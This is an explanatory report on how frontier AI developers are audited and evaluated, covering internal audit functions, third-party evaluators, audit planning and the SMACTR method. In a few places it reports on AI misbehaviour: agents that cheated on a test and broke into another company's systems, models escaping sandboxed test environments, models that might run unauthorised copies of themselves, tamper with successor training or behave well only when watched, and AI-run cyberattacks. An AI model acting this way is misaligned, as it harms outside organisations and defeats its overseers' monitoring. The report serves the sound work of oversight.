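# Internal audits, evaluations and third-party auditors at frontier AI companies

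## What does it mean to audit a frontier AI developer?

An audit of a frontier AI developer is a systematic check of the company's claims, systems and practices against stated criteria. The auditor examines evidence and reports a conclusion. Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI systems at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) limits frontier AI to general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best.

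Frontier AI companies test their own systems for dangerous abilities, decide whether their own safeguards are good enough, and write most of what the public learns about both. An audit is meant to give people outside the company better evidence than the company's own claims. Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field as of December 2025 and concluded that auditing in the full sense they describe did not yet exist. Most outside assessments up to then had been narrower, usually a set of tests on a single model.

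### Evaluation, verification, audit and assurance

Suppose a company claims that its model, the trained program that produces the answers, refuses requests for help with biological weapons. People can investigate that claim in several ways, depending on what they want to know.

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or is prevented from doing. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains that researchers typically give the system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. For example, a tester with a background in biology might write a thousand requests for dangerous information, some blunt and some disguised as coursework or fiction, and count how many the model refuses. A separate evaluation would measure what the model can do with the refusals switched off, because a refusal matters only if the model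 has something dangerous to withhold. Both tests produce a measurement, but if the model refuses 990 of the thousand requests, deciding whether the ten answers are tolerable takes more than that number.

Verification means confirming whether a specific claim is true. The claim that a model "refuses" certain requests is too vague to verify until the company specifies whether the model refuses all of them or nearly all, and whether this holds in every language and in products other firms build on the model as well as in the company's own app. The verifier can then check that the tested model is the one customers use, with the same filters, since a company may test one version honestly and change it a week later. The verifier can also rerun a sample of the company's tests to see whether the results match.

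In an audit, the auditor judges the safeguard against criteria, which may come from the company's own safety policy, the law or industry practice. The auditor examines both the model's answers and how the company runs the safeguard, including who can switch the refusals off and for which customers, how staff would learn that a dangerous answer had got through, and what they did the last time it happened. This would require test results, decision records and interviews. The auditor might conclude that the safeguard worked as the policy describes in certain products between two dates, with a list of exceptions.

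Assurance is the justified confidence that all this gives to someone who cannot check a claim themselves, such as an insurer or a health ministry. It depends on the evidence for the claim as well as on whether the claim is true. For example, METR (2026), a non-profit evaluator, reviewed an Anthropic report on one category of risk. It agreed that the risk was very low but judged the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. Brundage and colleagues propose four grades of confidence, which they call AI Assurance Levels.

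People in the field use "auditor" and "evaluator" loosely. In September 2026, NPR reported that six technology companies had signed a White House accord pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as though either would do. The two jobs can differ greatly. For example, an evaluator may find that a model refuses 990 out of 1,000 requests, but this doesn't show whether the company will act on the other ten.

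### The company, the auditor and the people who rely on the result

Every audit involves the organisation being examined (the auditee), the auditor, and the people who rely on the result. For a frontier AI developer, Brundage and colleagues count users, investors, insurers and policymakers among these people. An audit differs from ordinary consultancy because it has to serve them too, whereas a consultant has to satisfy only the client.

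Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for a developer not to publish all its evidence: some of the information would help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of training and computing power. Brundage and colleagues add that much of it takes expert judgement to interpret. An auditor can examine the confidential material on outsiders' behalf and publish a conclusion about it.

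Under this arrangement, readers must trust a conclusion without seeing everything behind it. Financial auditors have long faced this problem. Brundage and colleagues describe an "expectations gap" between the public, which tends to believe an audit rules out fraud, and auditors, whose mandate is more limited. The same gap could easily arise in AI. An auditor who spends a few weeks with documents the company selected may well find honest mistakes but is much less likely to expose deliberate deception. A reader who sees only the word "audit" cannot tell which kind of check took place.

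Internal checkers are employees, who may be the safety researchers who run the tests or members of an internal audit function, a team that assesses the company's risk management and reports to the board independently of senior management. A third-party assessor is an outside organisation that evaluates, reviews or audits the developer. Employees can see a great deal but have a stake in the result, while outsiders have less of a stake but often lack the access to judge the risk properly. Brundage and colleagues base much of their argument on this mismatch, and propose to resolve it by giving outsiders deep access under strict confidentiality.

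Some of the people making that case have an interest in it, though that does not make the argument wrong. *Frontier AI Auditing* has co-authors who work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which assess AI companies.

A developer remains responsible for its models when it brings in outside evaluators. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which announced a partnership with the consulting firm, Anthropic stated that the safety of its models remained its own responsibility and that the evaluators would make its accountability easier to verify.

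### A model, a system or a whole company

The company in the example made its claim about a model, but customers use a system. The system combines the model with input and output filters, standing instructions from the company, and tools such as web search. The company itself runs many models at once, stores them on its own computers and decides who gets which version. An auditor can examine the model, the system or the company, and a good result for one may not hold for the others.

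Brundage and colleagues call the mistake of treating a part as if it were the whole an "abstraction error", and they describe several ways to make it. All of them could undo the claim about biological weapons:

- The auditor tests the public product, while a partner or a group of employees uses another version with fewer restrictions.
- The company loosens a filter or adds a tool after the test, so that the result describes a system that no longer exists.
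- The model refuses a dangerous request in a chat window but helps when other software splits the task into a long chain of harmless-looking steps.
- A thief copies the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and runs it without the company's filters.

At least two frontier AI companies have already had research-related intellectual property stolen, according to the same paper. It recommends that auditors take the company as the main object of study and examine its models and systems, its computing hardware, and its governance (who decides what and how) together. Hardware matters because even an unannounced large training run uses chips, and an auditor who knows how the company allocates its chips can notice the run.

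The drawback of examining a company is that it takes months, cooperation and access to the company's secrets, whereas an outsider can test a public model in days with an ordinary account. In their survey of the field, Brundage and colleagues found that assessments concentrated on technical systems, often on models alone, and that few looked at safety culture or at how companies manage risk.

Another reason to look past the product is that a company may use a model for months before selling it. During this period of internal deployment, employees use the model to write code, run experiments or help build its successor. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the most severe risks may arise at this stage. A misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, might start running copies of itself inside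 the company without permission, or tamper with the training of the next model. Whether it succeeded would depend partly on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs. A test of the finished version shortly before release comes too late for these dangers and does not examine those procedures.

Until 2026 this was largely an argument about the future. That summer, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own over many steps) running inside OpenAI broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes this alongside Anthropic's disclosure that its own models had escaped supposedly sealed test environments and entered the systems of outside organisations. In both cases the agents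 were running in the developers' own tests, with no customer using a product.

### Safety frameworks and risk reports

An auditor needs criteria to check a company against, and frontier AI companies write much of this material themselves. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when they appear. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. In the running example, a framework might commit the company to add refusals and filters once a model can give real help towards a biological weapon. An auditor can then check whether the company ran the test, whether the model crossed the line, and whether the safeguards were added before release.

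If auditors only check a company against its own policy, the company can pass by writing an undemanding policy and complying with it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to apply regulations and industry best practice as well, although they acknowledge that standards for this work are still at an early stage.

A risk report is a developer's written argument, with evidence, about how large a given risk from its systems is. A system card, which usually accompanies a new model, lists test results, often with little detail on how the company reached them. A risk report must also reason from the results to a conclusion, and outsiders can challenge that reasoning. Anthropic published a pilot risk report on the models it had in use in the summer of 2025. It judged the risk that the models' misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe to be "very low, but not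 fully negligible".

Anthropic released two reviews along with the report, one by its own Alignment Stress-Testing Team and one by METR. METR received the unredacted report, sample data from earlier tests, and a draft of the internal review. The external review therefore relied partly on the internal one, and its quality depended on what Anthropic's staff had recorded and were willing to share.

### Who does the work

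The developers' own safety teams do most of the testing, since they have the models first and know them best. A handful of small research organisations do much of the work outside the companies. METR, a non-profit, measures how far AI systems can act on their own and reviews companies' risk reports. Apollo Research looks for models that covertly work against their developers' intentions. Transluce, another non-profit, studies behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task the score was meant to measure. SecureBio tests models' knowledge of biology and would be a natural choice to check the claim about biological weapons.

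Commercial firms have joined them. Accenture works at Anthropic through Faculty, its specialist AI business, and the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up such work. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, has an agreement with OpenAI. Scale AI developed tests with the US government, according to its announcement *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*.

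Governments also test models directly. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), originally called the US AI Safety Institute, have examined models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. But Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments could do most of the auditing, because governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists in such a fast-moving field. Brundage and colleagues would prefer private auditors to do the work while public authorities set minimum standards and punish negligence, as in financial auditing.

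### From GPT-4 to embedded evaluators

In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR dates its first evaluations in partnership with developers to March 2023, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. Over the next two years it tested more models, and Britain and the United States set up the first government institutes to do such testing. Attention then began to shift from models to the companies' own arguments, with METR's review of the Anthropic pilot report in October 2025, and from products to internal use. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the organisation access to their most capable internal models. After the incidents of summer 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to take in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work within a developer for a period with access close to that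 of staff. Anthropic named Accenture in September and took in a METR team in October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in early November, examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months. Transluce has agreed to a six-week pilot from early December and says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access will not be comparable to an employee's.

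## Who inside the company should check the safety work, and who should they report to?

Developers' own safety teams do most of the testing of frontier models, so someone else has to check their work. In other industries, large companies give this job to an internal audit function, whose head reports to the board of directors. The board oversees the executives and can replace them. But its outside members work part-time, and Schuett (2024) points out in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that they depend on the executives for information. An executive who wants to launch a model can therefore make it seem safer to the board than it is, without lying.

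### The Three Lines Model

The standard scheme for dividing responsibility for risk is set out in *The IIA's Three Lines Model*, published by the Institute of Internal Auditors, the auditors' international professional body. Most listed companies use it, according to Schuett. The first line is the people who make and deliver the product, who are responsible for its risks. The second line is specialists in fields such as compliance or information security, who support, monitor and challenge the first line. The third line is internal audit, which examines how well the company manages risk and reports its findings to the board. External auditors and regulators are outside the three lines.

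At an AI developer, the research teams that train models and the product teams that sell them make up the first line. The second includes the safety researchers who test for dangerous capabilities, the security staff, and the people who maintain the safety framework. The third would be a small team that trains no models and has no say in releases.

A company might claim that its model refuses requests for help with biological weapons. The product team would have to make the refusals work. The safety team would send the model a thousand dangerous requests, find that it answers ten, and advise on whether that is acceptable. An internal auditor would then check whether the requests resembled what a determined attacker would try, whether anyone had left out inconvenient ones, and whether the executive who approved the release had seen the result.

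The Institute stresses that the lines describe roles and need not match the organisation chart. One person can hold both first-line and second-line roles. This is likely at an AI developer, where a researcher may help train a model and also design a test of its dangers. Internal auditors cannot also take on either role, because auditors who make management decisions are no longer independent of those decisions.

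### Why the testing team cannot be the auditor

A team that runs dangerous-capability tests belongs to the second line, however honest and skilled its members are, because management uses its results to decide whether to release a model. For this reason, the Institute of Internal Auditors describes second-line roles as "never fully independent from management, regardless of reporting lines and accountabilities". Even a head of safety who reported straight to the board, as chief risk officers do at some banks, would have helped choose the tests and safeguards, so an auditor would have to examine her choices along with everyone else's.

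In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed its own safety policy. According to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), it had finished one round of evaluations three days late. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model try a task several times and counting the best attempt. The tests in one domain were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged that each lapse posed minimal risk. It then lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, because it believed rushing made the tests worse, and promised to track compliance better.

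The same company broke the rule, judged how much the breach mattered and then relaxed the rule. Few companies publish this kind of information, and the new interval may well have been sensible. But an internal auditor could have given the board a separate opinion on how serious the breach was and whether to relax the rule.

Schuett reserves the term "internal audit" for the third line, though people often use it for any audit by employees.

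Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, which reviewed the company's pilot risk report in 2025, comes closer than most to being a third line. Its job is to show how Anthropic's alignment methods could fail, and Schuett suggests that internal auditors with enough technical skill could run similar experiments. Such a team would also have to report to the board and stay out of the decisions it reviews to count as a third line.

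### Schuett's case for an internal audit function

Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, found no public sign that frontier developers had an internal audit function, a chief risk officer or a board risk committee. He argued that developers should borrow these arrangements from other industries before inventing new ones.

His main argument is that some risk management practices will be faulty and that nobody will notice unless it is someone's job to look. The people who build a model often evaluate it during training, and because they want to finish, they may unintentionally play down a worrying result. They may also fail to test for a dangerous capability. Even a careful laboratory test can fail to predict how a model behaves in the world, and a model able to deceive its testers might behave well only while they watch.

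An internal auditor could examine how the company decides which tests to run, sit in on discussions of the results and challenge convenient interpretations. The auditor could also hire an outside red team to attack the company's systems and find security weaknesses.

Schuett would also have the auditor check whether the company obeys its own safety framework. The frameworks he examined, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, contained promises to pause development if safeguards fell short. A pause is expensive, so the staff involved have a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are adequate. An auditor could interview them and read the records. Much of what this check was meant to cover has since gone. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, grades companies, reports that all three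 companies and Meta have weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally. Unless an outside standard also applies, an auditor can hold a company only to the promises it keeps in force.

Internal audit would also keep the board better informed, because its head would tell directors how far to trust the chief risk officer's estimate of a risk. Schuett's cautionary example is OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly because directors felt he had withheld information from them. Several of those directors resigned after an outcry. Many details were not public, and Schuett says it is hard to tell what an internal audit function would have changed.

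Schuett also proposes that whistleblowers could take their concerns to internal audit. Suppose an engineer thinks a model shows early signs of seeking power, and the head of the research team threatens to fire her if she says so. She could go to the internal auditors, who don't report to that manager and, as employees, can hear the details without secrets leaving the company. He concedes that this is not a typical task for internal auditors.

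The evidence comes from studies of other industries, which associate internal audit with stronger controls, better fraud prevention and better financial performance. But better-run companies may simply be more likely to have good auditors, and none of these studies concerns a frontier AI developer. Schuett's case therefore rests on an analogy, which is plausible because biased reporting to a part-time board is not unique to banks.

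### The objections, and how well he answers them

Internal audit slows down releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety research and risk assessment before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks an internal auditor would plausibly have found flaws in the methods. Correcting them might have taken weeks or months more. He argues that such delays serve society and often the developer itself, noting that Alphabet's market value fell by about $100 billion after Google's Bard chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration. The example only weakly supports his point, because investors can punish a wrong answer in a demonstration the same day, whereas a poor test for biological-weapons knowledge could go unpunished for years, and an auditor would most need to delay a release to fix tests of that kind.

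Executives may also find informal ways to influence auditors who are formally independent. Schuett accepts that every internal audit function faces this problem, and recommends outside auditors and red teams to complement internal audit.

Few job candidates know both frontier AI and internal auditing, which has traditionally concentrated on finance. Schuett would hire some professional auditors and teach them about AI, hire some AI governance experts and teach them to audit, and give both groups AI tools. That seems reasonable, although it would take time, and the auditors' methods would have to change as fast as the models do.

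Schuett does not estimate the cost. For a company that spends billions on computing, salaries probably matter less than the time its few safety researchers would spend answering an auditor's questions instead of doing research.

He addresses false reassurance only in a footnote, which mentions a long-standing worry that being seen to undergo an external audit can matter more to an organisation's legitimacy than anything the auditor does. Yet he tells developers that the first to set up an internal audit function would probably get most of the good publicity. A company that sets one up for the publicity has little reason to give the auditors power. His better answer is that society should not rely on voluntary adoption, and that the law may eventually have to require the function, as financial regulation already does.

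More checking can leave a board worse informed. If the safety team, the security team and two outside evaluators all report separately, directors may tire of reading, or may conclude that the safety framework works without learning that the company never put parts of it into practice. Schuett wants the different checkers to use the same terms and, where possible, submit joint reports. Internal audit would normally coordinate them.

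### Employees, outside specialists or both

Schuett left open how a developer would set up such a function. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) addresses that question, along with what audits should cover and how often audits should take place. A company can staff its internal audit function with its own employees, buy the whole service from an outside firm, or keep a core of its own auditors and bring in specialists for particular jobs, which the profession calls co-sourcing. Gomez and colleagues rate these options as follows, with "high" as the best mark in every column.

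| Option | Independence and credibility | Expertise | Protection of secrets | Value for cost and flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |
| Co-sourced | High | High | Medium | High |
| Outsourced | High | Medium | Low | Medium |

In-house auditors know the company, can follow a problem until someone fixes it, and work within the company's own security. But outsiders may suspect them of going easy on their own company. An in-house team also takes time to build and adds fixed costs. The company has plenty of AI experts but may have nobody who knows how to run an audit.

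An outside firm already has audit methods, experience of reporting to boards and knowledge of what other companies do. It can start quickly, though the company then has to pay for repeated tendering. It knows less about the company's systems, so it may have trouble telling whether a safeguard works in practice or only in the documents. The company must also either send very sensitive material outside or withhold it and get a shallower audit. Gomez and colleagues add that a firm selling consultancy to the same client has a conflict of interest, and paying outside auditors raises further problems.

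With co-sourcing, a chief audit executive leads the internal audit function from inside the company and decides what to audit. Outside experts join for work such as testing a model for sabotage. The chief audit executive can keep the most sensitive files in-house and give the experts checked answers to their questions. Gomez and colleagues prefer this arrangement because it is flexible. They see the coordination it requires as a drawback, because someone has to settle who owns a finding and who makes sure the company acts on it, but their table of ratings has no column for this. The ratings are their own judgements, since there were no AI developers with such functions to compare.

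Their example of co-sourcing is METR's review of Anthropic's pilot risk report, in which METR relied mainly on the company's responses to detailed assumptions and did not inspect the most sensitive evidence directly. The comparison is rather loose, because METR reviewed one report, whereas a co-sourced specialist would work to a board-approved audit plan under a chief audit executive responsible for following up the findings. The case does show that when secrecy keeps a specialist from inspecting evidence directly, the specialist's conclusion depends on whether the insiders answered correctly.

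Between 2018 and 2024, Monzo, a British online bank, moved from a fully outsourced internal audit function to a co-sourced one and then to a largely in-house one. Gomez and colleagues cite it to show that a young company can buy audit services quickly and build its own team later. Monzo's example shows that this transition is possible, but Gomez and colleagues offer no evidence on whether the bank's audits improved.

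Monzo began by outsourcing, but that option exposes the most secrets, and an AI developer's secrets may include model weights and instructions for getting round safeguards. It would be safer to appoint a chief audit executive first and then hire specialists to support that person, which is roughly what Gomez and colleagues recommend.

### What keeps an internal auditor independent

An auditor the chief executive can fire is unlikely to stay candid for long. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) therefore place internal audit under the board's protection, whether the auditors are employees or contractors.

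The board approves a charter that states what the auditors may examine and who they report to. The charter should give them unrestricted access to the records, people and premises they need. An AI developer would be wise to explicitly include unreleased models, test logs and records of release decisions, since managers could otherwise dispute what counts as a record.

The board also authorises the appointment and removal of the chief audit executive and approves the audit budget. Management can give its opinion on these decisions. The chief audit executive usually reports to the chief executive for everyday administration. The Institute considers this good practice because it gives the auditor standing with other managers. Reporting to a less senior executive can create a conflict of interest. The Institute's example is a chief audit executive who reports to the finance director and has to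 audit the treasury, which the finance director also runs. At an AI developer, the equivalent would be a chief audit executive who reports to the chief scientist and has to audit the capability tests that the chief scientist runs.

Directors should meet the chief audit executive without management present at least once a year, and preferably every quarter. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so an AI developer's board that meets the executive only once a year could hear about a faulty test three releases late.

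Cooling-off periods stop people from auditing their own work. If a chief audit executive temporarily runs an area outside audit, the Institute's standards require an independent third party to provide assurance for that area during the assignment and for 12 months afterwards. Gomez and colleagues apply the same idea to safety staff who move into the audit team.

Suppose the researcher who wrote the biological-weapons test becomes an internal auditor in March. Under a 12-month rule, she could not audit that test until the following March, even though she may be one of very few people able to judge it. By then, the company may have replaced the test. The sensible solution is for her to audit the cybersecurity tests while an outside specialist audits the biological-weapons test. This is perhaps the strongest practical argument for co-sourcing.

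### A founder-led company with a weak board

A company could adopt all of these safeguards and still have a timid auditor if its founder is also the chief executive, controls most of the shareholder votes and chose every director. The board would approve the audit charter, but the charter might cover product launches and omit the company's internal use of its own models. The board would also authorise the removal of the chief audit executive if the founder asked for it. The auditor would meet the directors privately, but would be reporting the founder's mistakes to people who owe their seats to the founder.

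The Institute of Internal Auditors requires the chief audit executive to confirm to the board at least once a year that the internal audit function is independent, and to report any interference. Warning signs include late or missing information, pressure to change a finding, and a budget too small for the work. If the company's structure prevents independence, the chief audit executive must document that too. These records would be very useful to a later investigator, but nobody has to act on them at the time.

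A board that cannot protect its own members is unlikely to be able to protect an auditor who reports to it. In 2023, OpenAI's board used its formal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned and most of the directors who had removed him left.

In a company its founder controls, the internal auditor needs to report to someone the founder cannot remove. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes one candidate, a body of five people with no financial stake in the company who can select and remove some of its directors, and eventually a majority. An audit head who reported to directors chosen this way would be harder to dismiss. A company without a similar body has to rely more on outside auditors and legal duties, and its internal audit function would mostly help a founder who already wanted to hear bad news.

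### What developers disclose

There is little public evidence of internal audit at frontier developers. In December 2025 Gomez and colleagues found little sign that anyone was providing assurance about the companies' governance or their compliance with their safety frameworks. Yet signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must assign responsibility for assurance about how they manage the most serious risks.

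The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) includes scores for six companies on whether an internal audit function took part in AI governance. One company scored 50 per cent, another 25 per cent and the other four zero. All six scored between 10 and 75 per cent for involving external auditors. The company with the highest score for a board committee that oversees risk, 90 per cent, scored zero for internal audit, so its directors apparently had no internal auditors to inform them. A year later the institute graded nine companies on governance and accountability more broadly. The best received a B and four failed.

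According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a risk report if the decision to go ahead rests partly on marginal risk, meaning the danger Anthropic adds to what other developers are already causing. An independent third party must review a report on a "highly capable" model if Anthropic has redacted it significantly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) defines "highly capable" as meaning roughly that models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that AI progress has doubled in pace, plausibly because of automated research.

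In April 2026, the trustees gained powers that don't depend on that bar. They can request an external review of a risk report, and Anthropic needs their approval for its choice of reviewers. The company must also brief them regularly. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, has since joined them, as Anthropic announced. The briefings still come from the company whose work the trustees are supposed to judge, a problem internal audit exists to solve. The power to request an external review is therefore probably more valuable than the briefings.

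Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of the policy, and since early 2026 they have also been able to make informal inquiries before deciding whether to report. However, Anthropic does not mention an internal audit function or a board safety committee in its public log of policy changes up to May 2026.

Schuett describes earlier arrangements at other developers. OpenAI announced a Safety Advisory Group with members from across the company, and its framework allowed the board to overrule management on certain decisions. Google DeepMind had a Responsibility and Safety Council, which focused mostly on the company's ethical principles. Both bodies could challenge a product team, but Schuett does not count either as internal audit.

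Stock market listings may make internal audit more common at frontier AI companies, because it is standard among listed companies. Anthropic has confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives it the option of going public. Investors will expect auditors who can check the accounts, but whether those auditors also examine tests for dangerous capabilities will depend on the scope the board gives them.

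## What should an internal audit cover, and how often?

The board of an AI developer sets the scope of internal audit mainly by approving an audit plan, which the chief audit executive drafts. The plan is a schedule of audits, usually for the next twelve months. A small team cannot examine everything in a year, so the plan also determines which safeguards will go without an independent check.

### From plan to report

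Internal auditors normally focus most of their effort on the areas with the highest residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after the company's existing safeguards. The alternative, auditing every department in rotation, would give travel expenses as much attention as the model weights.

Gomez and colleagues divide the work into five stages. First, the auditors learn how the organisation works from its strategy, board papers and safety framework. According to the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Developing a Risk-Based Internal Audit Plan*, they should also find out which risks others already check, and how robust those checks are. For example, if an outside firm has just tested the company's network security by trying to break in, the auditors may be able to use the firm's results.

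In the second stage, the auditors list the company's risks in a register and rate each one, usually for likelihood and impact. Gomez and colleagues offer a sample register with illustrative ratings. Theft of model weights by a foreign state scores 15 and is stable, while the risk that a capability test misses a dangerous ability scores 10 and is rising.

In the third stage, the auditors list everything they could examine, which the profession calls the audit universe. They trace how a risk would turn into harm and mark each point where a safeguard should stop it. Suppose criminals want to use a model for a large cyberattack. The company's tests should have revealed that the model could help them, and executives should have weighed that before release. Filters should block the dangerous answers, monitoring should detect any misuse that gets past the filters, and a response team should contain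 it. All of these safeguards go on the list, and some, such as the response team, protect against several risks.

The fourth stage is the plan, which sets out what the auditors will examine, when, for how many working days and with what evidence. The sample plan from Gomez and colleagues allots 100 days to the tests for cyberattack capabilities, 100 to the filters and 80 to incident response.

Finally, the auditors carry out each audit and report on it. They check whether a safeguard is well designed and whether it works in practice. For example, a rule that security staff must read every alert within an hour may be well designed, but the auditors still have to sample last month's alerts and count how many nobody opened.

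Each finding in the report has a risk rating, a recommendation, a management response and a named owner. In one hypothetical finding from Gomez and colleagues, a company's incident logs kept too little of each conversation, and routine deletion removed key data before anyone investigated. The auditors recommend keeping flagged sessions for longer, for example 90 days. If auditors saw too little evidence for a firm conclusion, they must state that they can give only limited assurance.

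### SMACTR, a method for auditing one system

Risk-based planning helps auditors decide where to look but gives them little guidance on how to examine a particular AI system. Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, proposed a procedure for this in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020). They named it SMACTR after its stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. The auditors work alongside the product team before launch and judge the system against the company's declared ethical principles. The paper illustrates the method with an invented consultancy that has two clients, one that wants a photo booth that takes the picture when the customer smiles and another that wants a tool to screen for child abuse.

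In the scoping stage, the auditors ask what the system is for and whom it could harm. The product team supplies its requirements and confirms which principles apply, and the auditors write an ethical review and a social impact assessment. An error by the photo booth would annoy or exclude a customer, while one by the screening tool could separate a family or leave a child in danger.

During mapping, the auditors establish who built what by interviewing the engineers, listing the people involved and reviewing the system's history. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety-engineering method for listing the ways a product could fail and the consequences. For the photo booth, they would note that it may fail for people with autism or people from cultures with different norms about smiling.

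During artifact collection, the auditors use a checklist to see whether the documents they need exist. Two important ones are the model card, which describes how the developers built the model and how well it works for different groups, and the datasheet, which does the same for the data. According to the smile detector's datasheet, nearly 78 per cent of the faces belong to people aged 45 or under. If documents are missing, the auditors can write them or require the product team to do so.

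Testing comes fourth so that the auditors can target the failures they have already identified. They try to make the system fail, then produce a chart that ranks each risk by likelihood and severity.

In the reflection stage, the auditors compare the results with the principles and agree with the engineers on a plan to fix the problems. They also write a history of the important design decisions and a summary report. The company might go ahead with the photo booth after retraining it on more varied faces and turning the smile trigger off by default, and it might cancel the screening tool.

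SMACTR leaves a record that a later investigator could follow. But Raji and colleagues demonstrated it only on invented cases, so they did not establish whether it finds faults that ordinary quality checks miss. They also don't say how auditors should choose which systems to examine, or how good a result has to be to be acceptable. The method suits a product with one intended use, such as a photo booth, better than a frontier model, which has many. It would probably work best at a frontier developer if auditors applied it to one claim at a time, such as the claim that a model refuses to help with biological weapons.

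### Models, systems and governance

Gomez and colleagues sort audits of a frontier developer into three levels.

A model-level audit covers what the model can do and how well its built-in safeguards work. Auditors check whether testers designed and ran the capability tests well enough to show the model's real abilities, and whether its filters withstand determined attempts to bypass them. This level gives the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, but the evidence goes out of date fastest because attackers find new methods and developers change the model. It is also the most expensive level because it needs scarce specialists and secure access to the model, and it can delay a release. Even a good result doesn't show whether someone could steal the weights.

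A system-level audit examines the safeguards around the model, such as access controls, activity logs, monitoring and incident response, which auditors can test in live operation. Ordinary IT and security auditors already have methods for much of this work, so the cost is moderate. Gomez and colleagues expect the conclusions to stay valid longer than conclusions about models, because companies usually change their infrastructure through deliberate projects. That may be too optimistic for monitoring AI agents, since a more capable agent may act in ways the monitor's designers never considered. A system-level audit can show that the company would notice when someone bypasses the model's refusals, but not how often that happens or whether the company should have released the model at all.

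A governance-level audit covers who makes decisions and what they know at the time. The auditors check whether the board oversees dangerous capabilities, whether the company follows its safety framework and whether its public statements are accurate. They rely mainly on interviews and documents, so this level is the least expensive and disruptive. Gomez and colleagues also consider it the most stable. However, frontier developers have rewritten their rules quite often, including their promises to pause development, so an auditor should check that last year's policy is still in force before relying on the previous audit's conclusion.

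The main weakness of a governance audit is that the documents can be in order while the safeguard has failed. Gomez and colleagues illustrate this with the 2017 data breach at Equifax, an American credit reporting agency. Equifax had risk registers and written incident-handling policies, but it left known software vulnerabilities unpatched, and attackers used them. The breach affected 148 million people, including 56 per cent of American adults, according to *The Equifax Data Breach* (2018), a report by the House Oversight Committee's majority staff. The committee called the breach "entirely preventable" in its announcement of the report, *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018).

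An auditor who read only the registers and policies could have concluded that Equifax was managing the risk well. Scanning a sample of servers for missing patches would have been more likely to expose the fault. Similarly, if an AI developer promises in its framework to monitor every internal agent, board minutes can show that the directors approved the promise, but the auditor also needs to compare the list of machines where agents run with the list the monitor covers.

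A company can combine all three levels, so that auditors may find at one level a weakness they missed at another. This takes the most work in total, but the auditors can share evidence between levels and schedule the work outside the busiest weeks before a release.

### How often to audit

The chief audit executive has to decide how often to revise the plan and how often to re-audit each area. Revising the plan takes few resources beyond the chief audit executive's time. The Institute of Internal Auditors requires a new risk assessment at least once a year, but encourages more frequent ones and suggests updating the plan every quarter or whenever needed. Gomez and colleagues regard a yearly plan with periodic updates as the minimum for a frontier developer. They note that in August 2025, Anthropic reported that humans were still closely directing the cyberattacks that used its model. By November,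 it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI carried out most of the operation. A plan that the board approved in July and did not update would have relied on an outdated view of the threat by November.

Auditing an area again takes much more staff time, because the auditors need interviews, documents and demonstrations from the same few people who do the safety work. Gomez and colleagues compare four approaches.

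| Approach | Best suited to | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Annual | Governance and stable systems | Findings can be out of date for months before the next audit |
| Half-yearly or quarterly | Models and the fastest-changing systems, especially after a serious failure | Takes a lot of time from safety and engineering staff |
| Ad hoc | Any level, after an incident or an unexpected change | Gives only limited assurance and may disrupt people who are still handling the incident |
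| Continuous | Systems whose safeguards leave digital records | Expensive to build, and the automated checks need checking too |

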